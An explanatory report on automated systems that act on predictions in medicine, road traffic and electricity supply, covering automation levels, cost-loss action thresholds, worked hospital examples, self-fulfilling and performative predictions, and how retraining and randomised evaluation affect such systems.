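# Automated systems that act on predictions in health care, city traffic and electricity supply

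## What it means for a system to act first

Some automated systems in medicine, road traffic and electricity supply predict imminent harm and act on the prediction without waiting for a patient, driver or control-room operator to ask. Engineers have built such systems for decades, and many still run on a few lines of arithmetic, with no machine learning.

An insulin pump can act before its wearer's glucose is low. A person with type 1 diabetes wears a glucose sensor under the skin, which sends the pump a reading every five minutes or so. The pump's software draws a line through the last few readings and extends it about half an hour ahead. If glucose is at 110 milligrams per decilitre and falling by 1.5 a minute, the line ends at 65. Clinicians usually count anything under 70 as low, so the pump stops delivering insulin, often while the wearer is asleep, and starts again once glucose is rising.

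A car with automatic emergency braking measures the gap to the vehicle in front and the speed at which the gap is shrinking. Dividing the gap by that speed gives the time to collision. For example, a 20-metre gap shrinking at 10 metres per second leaves two seconds. Usually a warning sounds first. If the driver does nothing and the remaining time drops below the manufacturer's limit, the car brakes.

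An electricity utility has more time to act. It uses the weather forecast and records of past demand to predict that tomorrow afternoon's air conditioning will push a substation, or the whole system, close to its limit. The next afternoon, it signals thermostats or switches in the homes of customers who have joined a programme, so the compressors run less for a few hours and the houses get a little warmer.

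Each of these is an *anticipatory intervention*, an action that a system takes or triggers because it predicts harm or need, before the person affected asks for it or a responsible human decides on it.

### Predicting, alerting and acting

Computer scientists have a related term, proactive computing, which goes back to David Tennenhouse around 2000. In *Comparing autonomic and proactive computing* (2003), Want, Pering and Tennenhouse described the work Intel's research arm was doing under that name on computers that "anticipate our needs and act on our behalf". They argued, in part, that people were acquiring dozens of computers each and did not have enough attention to operate them all, so people had to supervise the computers instead and step in only for critical decisions.

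*Proactive Computing* (Lee, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes predictive systems from proactive ones. A predictive system estimates a future state, and it becomes proactive only when it also decides whether and how to respond. Lee calls the difference between the two the prediction-to-action gap. In Lee's example, a system forecasts that its user will soon be stressed. It could notify the user, recommend rest, adjust the surroundings, wait, or do nothing, and the forecast alone does not determine which. The survey is conceptual and tests no system, but the distinction holds up well outside computing. In health care, for example, a sepsis model can make excellent predictions that feed into a useless treatment protocol.

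Lee's definition includes delivering information as well as acting, so a phone that shows a traffic delay without being asked would qualify. Anticipatory intervention is narrower and covers only action. It includes emergency braking but not a collision warning, which leaves the braking to the driver. Hospital warnings are a borderline case, since a nurse or doctor still gives the antibiotic. They are included because the software may have triggered blood tests or sped up treatment before anyone had made a diagnosis.

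A timer also goes off without anyone asking at that moment. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) exclude timers in *Proactive Service Agents*, a review of software assistants built on large language models, because the user chose both the moment and the action beforehand. They count an intervention as proactive only if the system adds something that the instruction did not contain, such as a moment, a goal or a commitment to act. The system must also have been able to stay silent or do something else. It must choose the action by estimating what the person wants and what will follow, and the aim must include a benefit that the user endorses or shares. In the case of central heating, which Want and colleagues used as their own example, a system that follows a schedule of morning and night temperatures is a timer, while one that combined room sensors with the family's calendar, and held back the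 heat because somebody was working late, would be making a decision.

Applied strictly, this definition would exclude some of the most consequential systems in the chapters that follow. Grid operators install relays that disconnect whole districts when the frequency of the supply falls below a fixed threshold. The relay must disconnect the district when that happens, and Tang and colleagues explicitly exclude mandatory escalations from their definition. The insulin pump is harder to classify. The manufacturer wrote the rule and the wearer switched it on, but neither could have said a day ahead when the insulin would stop. The term "anticipatory intervention" covers both the relay and the pump. A person who loses power is in much the same position whether a fixed rule or a learned model caused it. The term does not cover an ordinary timer, since a timer predicts nothing.

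### How much the machine does alone

The usual yardstick is a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. It became widely known through Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, who wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. In shortened form it runs:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
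2. It presents all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports only on request.
9. It acts, and its program determines whether to report.
10. It acts and takes no account of the person.

At levels 2 to 4, the system gives advice. At level 5, a human still decides, so anticipatory intervention in the full sense begins at level 6, where the system acts unless a human vetoes the action. Most of the systems in this report are at level 6 or at level 7, where the system acts and then reports what it did.

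Parasuraman and colleagues also split automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a different level of automation at each stage. A hospital warning system automates the first two stages almost completely and leaves most of the rest to staff. Emergency braking automates all four. In many air-conditioning programmes, software makes the forecast, an employee of the utility approves the switch-off, and the switches then turn off the air conditioners automatically. For the employee this is level 5, but for the householder it is level 7, or level 8 if no message arrives. The scale refers to "the human" as if there were only one, but medicine, traffic and electricity usually involve at least two people, one who oversees the system and one on whom it acts.

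Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the scale for a different reason. A single line from human control to computer control implies that more automation always means less human control, and he thinks designers have believed this for too long. He proposes separate axes for automation and human control. A modern camera, for example, automates a great deal but leaves the photographer in charge. According to Shneiderman, Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected.

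The objection is a good one for cameras but has less force where time is short. Shneiderman concedes this, placing airbags, pacemakers and implanted defibrillators in a region of high automation and low human control because no one could intervene fast enough. He asks instead for very careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring in use. So for the fastest systems, people have to exercise control earlier, when they choose the settings, or later, when they review what happened.

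### Terms

*Lead time* is the interval between the prediction and the moment the predicted event would occur. It was about half an hour for the pump above and two seconds for the car. If a person is to respond, they have to notice the problem, think and react within the lead time.

A *false alarm*, or false positive, is a prediction of an event that would not have happened, as when a car brakes hard for a metal sign above the road. *Precision* is the share of alarms after which the predicted event happens, or would have happened if nobody had acted. If a ward receives 100 sepsis warnings and 20 of those patients were heading for sepsis, precision is 20 per cent. Precision is hard to measure when the alarm has led to action. If a pump stops the insulin and glucose levels off at 85, nobody can tell from that night's record alone whether it would otherwise have fallen too low. Tang and colleagues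 describe the opposite problem in software assistants, which collect no evidence on whether help was needed when they stay silent.

The *action threshold* is the predicted probability above which the system acts. The *treatment effect* is the difference the action makes to the outcome, which is distinct from the risk of that outcome without the action. For example, if a patient is at high risk of dying from something that antibiotics do not affect, the treatment effect of an antibiotic is zero.

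A *closed loop* is a system that measures, decides and acts repeatedly without a human step in between. In automated insulin delivery, each dose affects later readings, which affect later doses. Want and colleagues made closed-loop operation one of their design principles because some tasks in the physical world need a faster response than any person could give. A utility that sends one switch-off signal based on yesterday's forecast has automated an action without closing a loop.

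A *declared need* is one the person has stated. Many insulin pumps rely on the wearer to announce a meal and its carbohydrates, which declares a need for insulin. An *inferred need* is one the system has deduced from data. A pump that raises the dose because glucose is climbing has inferred a meal, or something with a similar effect on glucose.

*Advance consent* is agreement to a class of future actions rather than to each one separately. A customer who joins an air-conditioning programme in May has agreed to switch-offs in July without knowing the dates. Tang and colleagues propose that software keep a ledger of what each person has authorised, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified act of consent, change or withdrawal could alter the ledger, so tolerating one intervention would not count as permission for the next. An *override* is a human's power to stop or reverse an automated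 action, for example by turning a thermostat back down. People can use this power only if they know there is something to override. Shneiderman gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose manual did not mention the automatic system that was involved in two fatal crashes.

In electricity supply, *demand response* means lowering or shifting customers' use to suit the state of the grid, usually with their agreement. *Load shedding* means deliberately disconnecting customers, without asking them first, to keep the rest of the grid running.

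### The main cases

The entries below describe typical designs. Products and programmes vary, most of all in who can stop them.

| System | Prediction | Lead time | Action | Who can stop it | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump with predictive suspension | Low blood sugar | About 30 minutes | Stops insulin, then resumes | The wearer | Formula: a line through recent readings |
| Closed-loop insulin delivery | Glucose above or below the target range | Half an hour to a few hours | Adjusts insulin every few minutes | The wearer, by returning to manual control | Formula; some adapt to the wearer's past data |
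| Implanted defibrillator | A dangerous heart rhythm that will not end by itself | Seconds to about a minute | Paces or shocks the heart | In practice nobody at that moment; a clinician beforehand, through the settings | Mostly fixed rules on heart rate and duration |
| Hospital warning | Sepsis or sudden decline | Hours | Alerts staff; may set off tests or treatment | Nurse or doctor | Fixed criteria, a scoring formula or a learned model |
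| Automatic emergency braking | Collision | A second or two | Brakes | The driver, in many models, by steering or accelerating | Formula for time to collision; learned models often recognise the obstacle |
| Adaptive traffic signals and motorway ramp meters | Arriving vehicles and queues | Seconds to minutes | Changes the timing of the lights | Control-room staff; drivers cannot | Mostly formulas; learned models in some newer systems |
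| Air-conditioning control | A peak in demand | Hours to a day | Raises thermostat settings or pauses compressors | The utility; the customer where the programme allows it | Statistical or learned forecast, often with a person's approval |
| Emergency load shedding | Collapse of the grid | Seconds | Disconnects districts | Nobody in time | Fixed rule on frequency |

The defibrillator and the load-shedding relay act on predictions that people made in advance, whereas the pump computes its own forecast. Cardiologists and engineers worked out that a heart rate above a certain level for a certain time, or a grid frequency below a certain level, tends to end in disaster, and they built that judgement into the trigger.

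The table also differs from a pattern in Lee's survey, which groups forecasts of seconds or minutes with low risk and low autonomy, and forecasts of weeks or months with high risk and high autonomy. In the table, the machines with the shortest lead times are the most independent, because a lead time of two seconds is the main argument for letting them act without the driver.

### Kinds of evidence

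Tang and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy on stored data does not predict whether deploying it will help anyone, so the evidence has to come from systems in use. A *randomised trial* assigns people, wards or sites by chance to have the system or not. This makes the groups alike apart from luck, so a difference in outcomes can be attributed to the system, at least for the sort of people who enrolled. However, trials are often too small or too short to catch a rare malfunction. A *before-and-after study* compares outcomes before and after a system is switched on, without assigning groups by chance. It can cover a whole city or hospital under ordinary conditions, but changes that would have happened anyway can be mistaken for effects of the system. For example, if a council puts new signals at its worst junction after an unusually bad year, there will probably be fewer crashes there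 whatever the signals do. Accident investigations and recalls can establish how a failure happened from a single event, such as that a sensor failed, the software misread the result and the operator had no way to intervene. They cannot give a failure rate, because nobody investigates the thousands of nights on which a pump worked. Interviews and surveys are the best source on what people understood when they agreed to a system and why some of them later switched it off. They are poor evidence on whether it prevented harm, since a driver whose car braked by itself cannot know what would have happened otherwise.

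## How likely must harm be before acting pays

A system that acts on predictions will sometimes act when no harm was coming, so its designers have to decide how probable the harm must be before the action is worth its cost. Suppose the action costs C each time and the harm costs L. The action prevents a share e of the harms that would otherwise happen. If p is the probability of harm, doing nothing costs pL on average. Acting costs C, plus (1 − e)pL for the harm that gets through anyway. Acting is therefore cheaper when

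C + (1 − e)pL < pL

which simplifies to

p > C/(eL).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It is low when the action has little downside or the harm is severe, and high when the action often fails. C and L can be measured in money, days in hospital or any other unit, as long as both use the same one.

The rule comes from weather forecasting. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, traces it to a 1922 article by Anders Ångström. The basic version assumes that protection prevents the whole loss, so e is 1 and the threshold is C/L. Thompson (1972), in *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting*, reasons that protection is worthwhile when PL is greater than C. Richardson also covers partial protection, by dividing the cost of acting, C, by the preventable loss, eL.

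Thresholds tend to be low in practice. Richardson lists estimates of C/L from earlier research: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft carries, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A raisin grower who protects the crop whenever the chance of rain reaches 3 per cent may do so needlessly most of the time and still save money overall. A high rate of false alarms therefore does not prove that a system acts too readily.

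Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought the idea into medicine in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues wrote in *The threshold model revisited* (2018) that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. In the terms used here, H is C and B is eL − C, so the threshold is again C/(eL). Felder and Mayrhofer added a separate risk that treatment fails in *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017).

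Djulbegovic and colleagues apply the rule to rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, in patients who have already had one. In a randomised trial, 7.1 per cent of patients on placebo had another clot, against 1.3 per cent on the drug, so e is about 0.81. They put the drug's added risk of bleeding at 4.8 percentage points. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the threshold is 0.048/0.812, or 5.9 per cent. The average trial patient's risk of another clot without the drug was just above that.

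The same paper describes an easy mistake in this calculation. A doctor might take p as the probability of clotting disease, define that disease by the clots themselves, and then also include the 7.1 per cent chance of a clot in the loss. This counts the risk twice and gives a threshold of 83 per cent, which no guideline recommends. For an anticipatory system, p should be the probability of the harm itself, such as a clot or a collision, and L the loss that harm would cause.

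### Ten thousand patients

An invented example shows what the rule means for a hospital. Of 10,000 patients, 2 per cent, or 200, will deteriorate. A model with a sensitivity of 80 per cent flags 160 of them. Its specificity is 90 per cent, so it also flags 10 per cent of the 9,800 patients who will stay well, or 980. Of the 1,140 alarms, 160 are right, a precision of 14 per cent. About six alarms in seven are false, even though the model sounds accurate, because the patients who will stay well outnumber the others by 49 to 1.

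Suppose treatment costs 1 unit and a deterioration costs 20. If treatment prevents half of deteriorations, the threshold is 1/(0.5 × 20), or 10 per cent. The model's precision is above that, so treating every patient it flags is worthwhile. Treatment costs 1,140 and prevents 80 deteriorations, which saves 1,600, for a net gain of 460. If treatment prevents only 30 per cent of deteriorations, the threshold rises to 16.7 per cent and the hospital loses 180 by acting on the same alarms. The proportion of deteriorations prevented is an average, and treatment may do nothing for a particular patient.

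Richardson judges a forecast by comparing it with the best a user could do without it. Without a forecast, the hospital would do best to treat nobody, since treating all 10,000 patients would cost 10,000 and save 2,000. With a perfect forecast, it would treat only the 200 who needed it, for a net gain of 1,800. At e = 0.5, the model delivers about a quarter of that gain.

The base rate, meaning the share of patients who would deteriorate without the action, matters as much as the model. In a unit where 10 per cent deteriorate, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 1,700 alarms, of which 800 would be right, a precision of 47 per cent. On a quieter ward where 0.5 per cent deteriorate, there would be 1,035 alarms and only 40 would be right. Acting on them would lose 635 units, even with the more effective treatment. A hospital that buys a model because it did well in an intensive care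 unit could easily end up acting at a loss on its general wards.

Precision is also an average over all the alarms, whereas the threshold applies to each one. Suppose that the 570 flagged patients with the lowest scores include only 30 who will deteriorate, or about 5 per cent. Treating those 570 costs 570 and saves 300, so not treating them raises the net gain from 460 to 730. Choosing patients by score works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 12 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 12 per cent deteriorate. Richardson notes that forecasters can generally correct a biased forecast by relabelling its probabilities.

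### Acting early or waiting for a better forecast

Suppose those 1,140 alarms come six hours before the deterioration. One hour before it, many of the patients who looked worrying have improved, so the model raises only 400 alarms for the same 160 cases, and precision rises to 40 per cent. However, treatment that starts later may prevent less harm.

| Alarm | Alarms | Correct | Share of harm prevented (e) | Saved | Spent | Net gain |
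|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours ahead | 1,140 | 160 | 0.5 | 1,600 | 1,140 | 460 |
| One hour ahead | 400 | 160 | 0.3 | 960 | 400 | 560 |
| One hour ahead | 400 | 160 | 0.2 | 640 | 400 | 240 |

In this example, waiting spares 740 patients a needless treatment. The hospital does better to wait if late treatment prevents more than about 27 per cent of deteriorations, and otherwise does better to act early. The example assumes that no patient deteriorates sooner than expected. If some did, that would favour acting early.

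Weather forecasts seem to get better as the event approaches. Thompson estimated how much more American forecast users could save if they made their decisions without error. The extra saving was about 3 per cent of the losses that protection could prevent for forecasts three hours ahead, and nearly 30 per cent for seasonal forecasts, so existing short-range forecasts left much less room for improvement. The comparison is rough, because the three-hour forecasts were of cloud height and visibility at airports and the seasonal ones were of temperature and rainfall.

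Extra information is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. If a doctor would treat the patient whatever the next reading showed, waiting for it just delays the treatment. Pauker and Kassirer worked this out for diagnostic tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), deriving two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat immediately above the upper one. In between, the doctor should order the test and let the result decide. Watching a patient for five more hours is a similar kind of test, with the drawback that treatment becomes less effective in the meantime.

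This suggests that treating some patients early and others late would be better than treating them all at the same stage. Suppose that 200 of the six-hour alarms are much more certain than the rest and include 80 of the 160 cases. Treating those 200 patients immediately, at e = 0.5, gains 600. The other 940 alarms also include 80 cases, only 8.5 per cent, so treating them immediately would lose 140. If staff watch these 940 patients instead, and 200 of them, including all 80 cases, still have an alarm at one hour, treating those 200 at e = 0.3 gains 280. The mixed plan therefore gains 880, compared with 460 for treating everyone early and 560 for treating everyone late. Researchers have tested waiting in practice with implanted defibrillators, comparing earlier with later shocks in a randomised trial.

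### Actions that cannot be undone

Waiting matters most when the action is irreversible. Take one patient whose risk is 12 per cent at six hours, and assume that nobody can stop the treatment or recover its cost once it has begun. Treating now gains 0.2 on average (1.2 saved, 1 spent), so the basic formula favours treatment. But suppose staff can check again at one hour, when 40 per cent of alarms are right and e is 0.3. There is a 30 per cent chance that the alarm will persist and staff will treat the patient, so waiting costs 0.3 and saves 0.72 on average, a net gain of 0.42. Waiting is therefore better, although the patient's risk is above the 10 per cent threshold. By the same calculation, treating immediately is better only when the risk is above 15.4 per cent.

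The threshold is much lower if staff can stop the treatment. Suppose they start immediately and stop after five hours if the alarm has cleared, so that the treatment costs 0.2 instead of 1. Starting early then beats waiting at any risk above 4.4 per cent. This threshold is less than a third of the previous one, although the effectiveness of the treatment and the harm from deterioration are unchanged.

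Suspending delivery from an insulin pump is closer to reversible, since the pump can start again within minutes and the wearer has missed only a little insulin. A defibrillator's shock cannot be undone. A grid operator can reconnect a district after load shedding, but residents will still have gone hours without power.

Irreversible harm can justify acting at a lower probability. The formula minimises average cost over many decisions, which is little use to someone who could not survive a single large loss. For businesses with little capital, Thompson proposes a more cautious rule, under which they protect themselves more often than the formula recommends. In *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, Carter (1972) used five-hour forecasts of cloud height at Seattle to calculate what such caution would cost aircraft operators. Their total weather expenses were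 11.2 per cent of preventable losses under the cautious rule and 10.3 per cent under the ordinary one. Many patients facing a risk of death would presumably accept a similar increase in average cost.

### Who sets the costs, and who bears them

Someone has to choose the values of C and L in the formula, and a yes-or-no alarm doesn't show users which values were chosen. Carter points out that a forecaster who predicts whichever outcome is more likely is assuming a cost-loss ratio of 0.5 for everyone. Richardson examined yes-or-no rain forecasts made five days ahead and found that users with a ratio near 0.3 got up to 40 per cent of the value of a perfect forecast, while those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no value. All users did better when they were given probabilities and set their own thresholds. Nelson and Winter argued in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions* (1960) that forecasters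 could make their forecasts more valuable by communicating them better, without making them more accurate. But a driver has no time to consult a probability before the car brakes, so the manufacturer has to choose one threshold for all its customers.

People can differ widely over these values. In research cited by Djulbegovic and colleagues, most patients considered a bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold for rivaroxaban from 5.9 to 4.4 per cent. Some would accept 22 extra bleeds to avoid one clot, and for them the threshold is 0.3 per cent. A hospital using a single threshold would go against some of these patients' priorities. Its choice of threshold will also depend on which costs it counts. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) explained that the right cut-off for a test can be different for health costs and financial costs.

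C and L may also fall on different people. *Decision Theory in Medicine* (1978), a review, notes that doctors have mostly used decision analysis for an individual's choices, and it places choices made for a group under welfare economics and moral philosophy. In the hospital example with e = 0.5, treatment prevents deterioration in 80 patients and does not benefit the other 1,060 who receive it. All of them may accept this beforehand because nobody knows who the 80 will be. Acting is harder to justify when C always falls on the same people. If a utility protects the whole grid by switching off air conditioning mainly in one district, it may do more good than harm overall, but that district's residents could still be worse off every time.

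The formula also treats each decision as separate, but a run of false alarms can change how people respond to the next alarm. In an experiment on cockpit traffic alerts, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots complied less as false alerts became more common. They also did better on their simultaneous flying task, so ignoring a poor alarm had some benefit. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note on public warnings, reports that a single false alarm usually does not reduce later response if people understand why it happened, but that warnings for hazards with a high share of false alarms become less effective over time at getting people to act.

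In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) extended the cost-loss model by making users' compliance depend on the false alarm rate. The warning threshold then affects how users respond to every warning, including the correct ones. If nurses in the hospital example ignored 40 per cent of alarms at random, the net gain would fall from 460 to 276. A somewhat higher threshold could therefore be worthwhile, even if it meant missing a few cases. An automatic system does not depend on compliance, but its users can switch it off if it too often acts when it doesn't need to.

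The calculation does not include consent. A householder who agreed to let the utility control the air conditioning can have the same p, C, L and e as a neighbour who refused.

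## Why an accurate prediction may not justify the action

In the hospital example, the action prevented the same share of harm, e, for every patient. In practice e can vary a great deal, and a model that predicts risk gives no information about it.

Suppose a ward has enough staff to treat 100 patients and must choose between two groups of 100. Without treatment, 40 per cent of group A would deteriorate, and treatment prevents a tenth of those deteriorations. In group B, only 20 per cent would deteriorate, but treatment prevents half of those deteriorations. A model that perfectly predicts the risk without treatment ranks group A first, yet treating group A would prevent 4 deteriorations and treating group B would prevent 10. At the costs used before, 1 unit for treatment and 20 for a deterioration, the risk threshold for treatment is 50 per cent in group A and 10 per cent in group B. The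 ward would lose 20 units overall by treating group A and gain 100 by treating group B.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of choosing who receives an intervention. Let Y(0) be the outcome for a person if nobody intervenes, Y(1) the outcome if somebody does, and X what the organisation knows about that person. If Y is a harm, predictive targeting selects people with a high E[Y(0) | X], their expected risk without the intervention. Interventional targeting selects people with a high E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], the expected reduction in harm. Group A has an expected risk of 0.40 and an expected reduction of 0.04, and group B has 0.20 and 0.10, so predictive targeting would select group A first and interventional targeting would select group B first.

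Liu and colleagues describe a real case from American unemployment insurance. Officials scored claimants from 1 to 20 on how long they were likely to stay on benefits, and required those with high scores to attend employment and training services. Black and colleagues (2003) built a model that predicted this better than earlier models in other states, but found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

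Organisations still tend to use risk, partly because it is much easier to estimate. A hospital can look up what happened to a patient it treated, but not what would have happened to that patient without treatment. There can also be moral reasons to help the people in greatest danger first, even if others would benefit more. Liu and colleagues accept this, but want designers of such rules to defend them on moral grounds and not present them as efficient.

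### Predictions that bring about their own outcome

Doctors sometimes withhold treatment because a patient's prognosis is poor. In small cell lung cancer, for example, they use prognostic scores to avoid over-treating patients they expect to do badly. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the danger with a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer end-stage patients because of the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the best outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who would benefit and gives radiotherapy only to patients who don't.

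Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When the centre treats everyone, 60 of those with slow tumours and 40 of those with fast ones survive six months. Radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours, but without it only 20 of the patients with fast tumours survive. The new policy therefore leads to 20 more deaths within six months, yet the model appears to improve. The usual measure of how well a model separates two outcomes is the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

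Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved a general version for a simple setting, in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. If the treatment never does harm and doctors now reserve it for patients with a good outlook, the AUC stays the same or rises, whether the new policy takes an effective treatment away from some patients or gives it to some who previously went without. In their simulations, harmful policies occurred with ordinary treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The work used no patient data, so it doesn't show how often hospitals make this mistake.

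Checking calibration would have revealed the problem at the cancer centre, because the model predicted 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 per cent survived. But calibration also changes when a model improves outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved, in the same simple setting, that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

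Retraining is a common response to lost calibration, but at the cancer centre it would make matters worse. The retrained model would predict 20 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the centre would go on withholding radiotherapy from them, and 20 per cent would survive. The predictions would then be accurate, so they would give no one a reason to reconsider the policy.

Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt described this kind of feedback mathematically in 2020, under the name *performative prediction*. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcomes it is about. The 2026 survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* gives the example of a route that becomes congested when enough drivers take it after being told it is the fastest. It also describes a cycle in which developers fit a model, deploy it and find that the data have shifted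 in response.

The 2020 paper proposed a condition called performative stability, which *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes as a fixed point where predictions are calibrated against the outcomes that result from acting on them. Retraining at such a point gives back the same model. The retrained radiotherapy model meets this condition, so stability is not evidence that a system helps anyone. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved more generally that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence them, but that the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

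### Successful prevention looks like error

Suppose a system raises 200 alarms, and the predicted event would follow 100 of them if nobody acted. Its precision is 50 per cent. Staff act on every alarm and prevent 60 events. That leaves 40 events after 200 alarms, so measured precision is 20 per cent. If the system also missed 25 events, its measured sensitivity falls from 80 per cent (100 out of 125) to 62 per cent (40 out of 65). If the staff's action had prevented no events, measured precision and sensitivity would have stayed at 50 and 80 per cent, and the system would have looked more accurate.

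Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such systems "beneficial self-defeating", and warn that a hospital monitoring only accuracy might withdraw one that was helping patients. They also worked out how to interpret a fall in AUC. If nobody received the treatment before and high-risk patients now do, a fall suggests benefit, because the high-risk patients' outcomes have moved closer to everyone else's. If everybody received it before and doctors now restrict it to high-risk patients, a fall suggests that low-risk patients are doing worse without it. These rules hold only in their simple setting. In other settings, the AUC may also fall because a model developed in one hospital works badly in another.

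### Damage from retraining

Hospitals retrain their models because patients and medical practice change. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, cites a simulation of the disruption caused by COVID-19 in which retrained sepsis models outperformed those that weren't retrained. But the new data also contain the effects of the models' own alarms.

Suppose the action threshold for the 200 patients with alarms is 30 per cent. The original model put their risk at 50 per cent, but after launch only 20 per cent have the event because staff act on the alarms. A model retrained on those records rates similar patients at 20 per cent and raises no alarm. Staff stop acting, and 100 of the next 200 have the event. A third model, trained on that round, puts the risk back at 50 per cent and the alarms resume. If this cycle continues, the hospital protects only alternate groups of patients.

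Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), simulated such effects with records of 130,000 intensive care admissions from two American hospital groups, Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission. The researchers varied how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked, and altered the recorded outcomes to match. They held sensitivity at 90 per cent and looked at three situations:

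| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Retraining a mortality model once after use | It lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity |
| Building a mortality model after a kidney injury model had been in use | It lost 8 to 15 per cent of its specificity |
| Using both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 per cent |

Lower specificity means more false alarms. In the earlier hospital example, with 9,800 patients who would stay well, each percentage point of specificity lost would add 98 false alarms. The second result shows that a model can perform worse even if nobody has used it before. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that preventing one condition can also prevent a death it would have caused, which changes the records that developers would use to build a mortality model.

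The ranges are wide because they cover different assumptions about doctors and treatments, and hospitals rarely know in advance which will hold. The study also covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive care data. The researchers found no updating method that worked everywhere, and according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), they advised developers to simulate their updating plan at each site before using it. They also wanted hospitals to record when a prediction had influenced care. Girish Nadkarni, a senior author, cautioned against concluding that predictive models are unreliable, and compared them to other medical tools that need regular maintenance.

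*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* also reports that retraining on the full history is more robust than updating on recent data alone. In the 200-patient example, this would only delay the problem. One untreated round at 50 per cent and one treated round at 20 per cent average 35 per cent, which is still above the threshold. After another treated round of the same size, the average falls to 30 per cent and the alarms stop.

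### Ways to evaluate a system that changes what it predicts

The most direct remedy is to choose at random which alarms staff act on. If they act on half of the 200 alarms, about 50 events will follow the 100 alarms they leave alone and about 20 will follow the 100 they act on. The untreated half shows that precision is 50 per cent, and comparing the two halves shows that the action prevents 60 per cent of events. A hospital needs both figures to work out whether acting on the alarms is worthwhile.

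Liu and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind in the courts of Dane County, Wisconsin, between 2017 and 2019. A computer calculated a risk score for every defendant awaiting trial, but judges saw the score only in randomly chosen cases. Seeing it made a negligible difference to their decisions overall, and little difference to whether defendants missed court or committed new crimes. Researchers could not have learned this from the score's accuracy.

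Randomising patients individually has a weakness, because a doctor who receives warnings about some patients may begin to treat the others differently. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer to randomise caregivers, giving the model to only some of them. Trials also need to be large enough to show what happens when the system is busy. Liu and colleagues mention a digital health programme that did well in a pilot but was ineffective in a larger trial, because limited staff could not reach so many patients in time.

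Before launch, a hospital can run a model silently, recording its predictions without showing them to anyone. Similarly, a carmaker can log when its software would have braked. Such silent tests measure precision and sensitivity before the system has changed anything, and they do not expose anyone to needless action. However, they cannot show whether acting on the predictions would help, and their results go out of date.

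Hold-out groups can keep that information current. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating a model safely requires recent data on patients who received ordinary care without it. Otherwise, the new score estimates the risk that remains after doctors have seen the old score and perhaps acted on it. In the retraining example, a few hospitals without the alarms would continue to record a risk of 50 per cent, and developers could train the new model on their data.

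Researchers can sometimes estimate a treatment's effect without withholding it from anyone who would otherwise receive it. If a system acts when risk reaches 30 per cent, people at 29 and 31 per cent are nearly alike, but the system acts only on those at 31, so a difference in their outcomes is probably due to the action. This method, called regression discontinuity, suits automatic systems because the threshold alone determines whether they act. But it measures the effect only for people near the threshold. Far above it, there may be no comparable people on whom the system did not act. Where doctors make the final decision, they may respond to signs that are not in the records, such as how ill a patient looks, and this can make a good treatment appear harmful.

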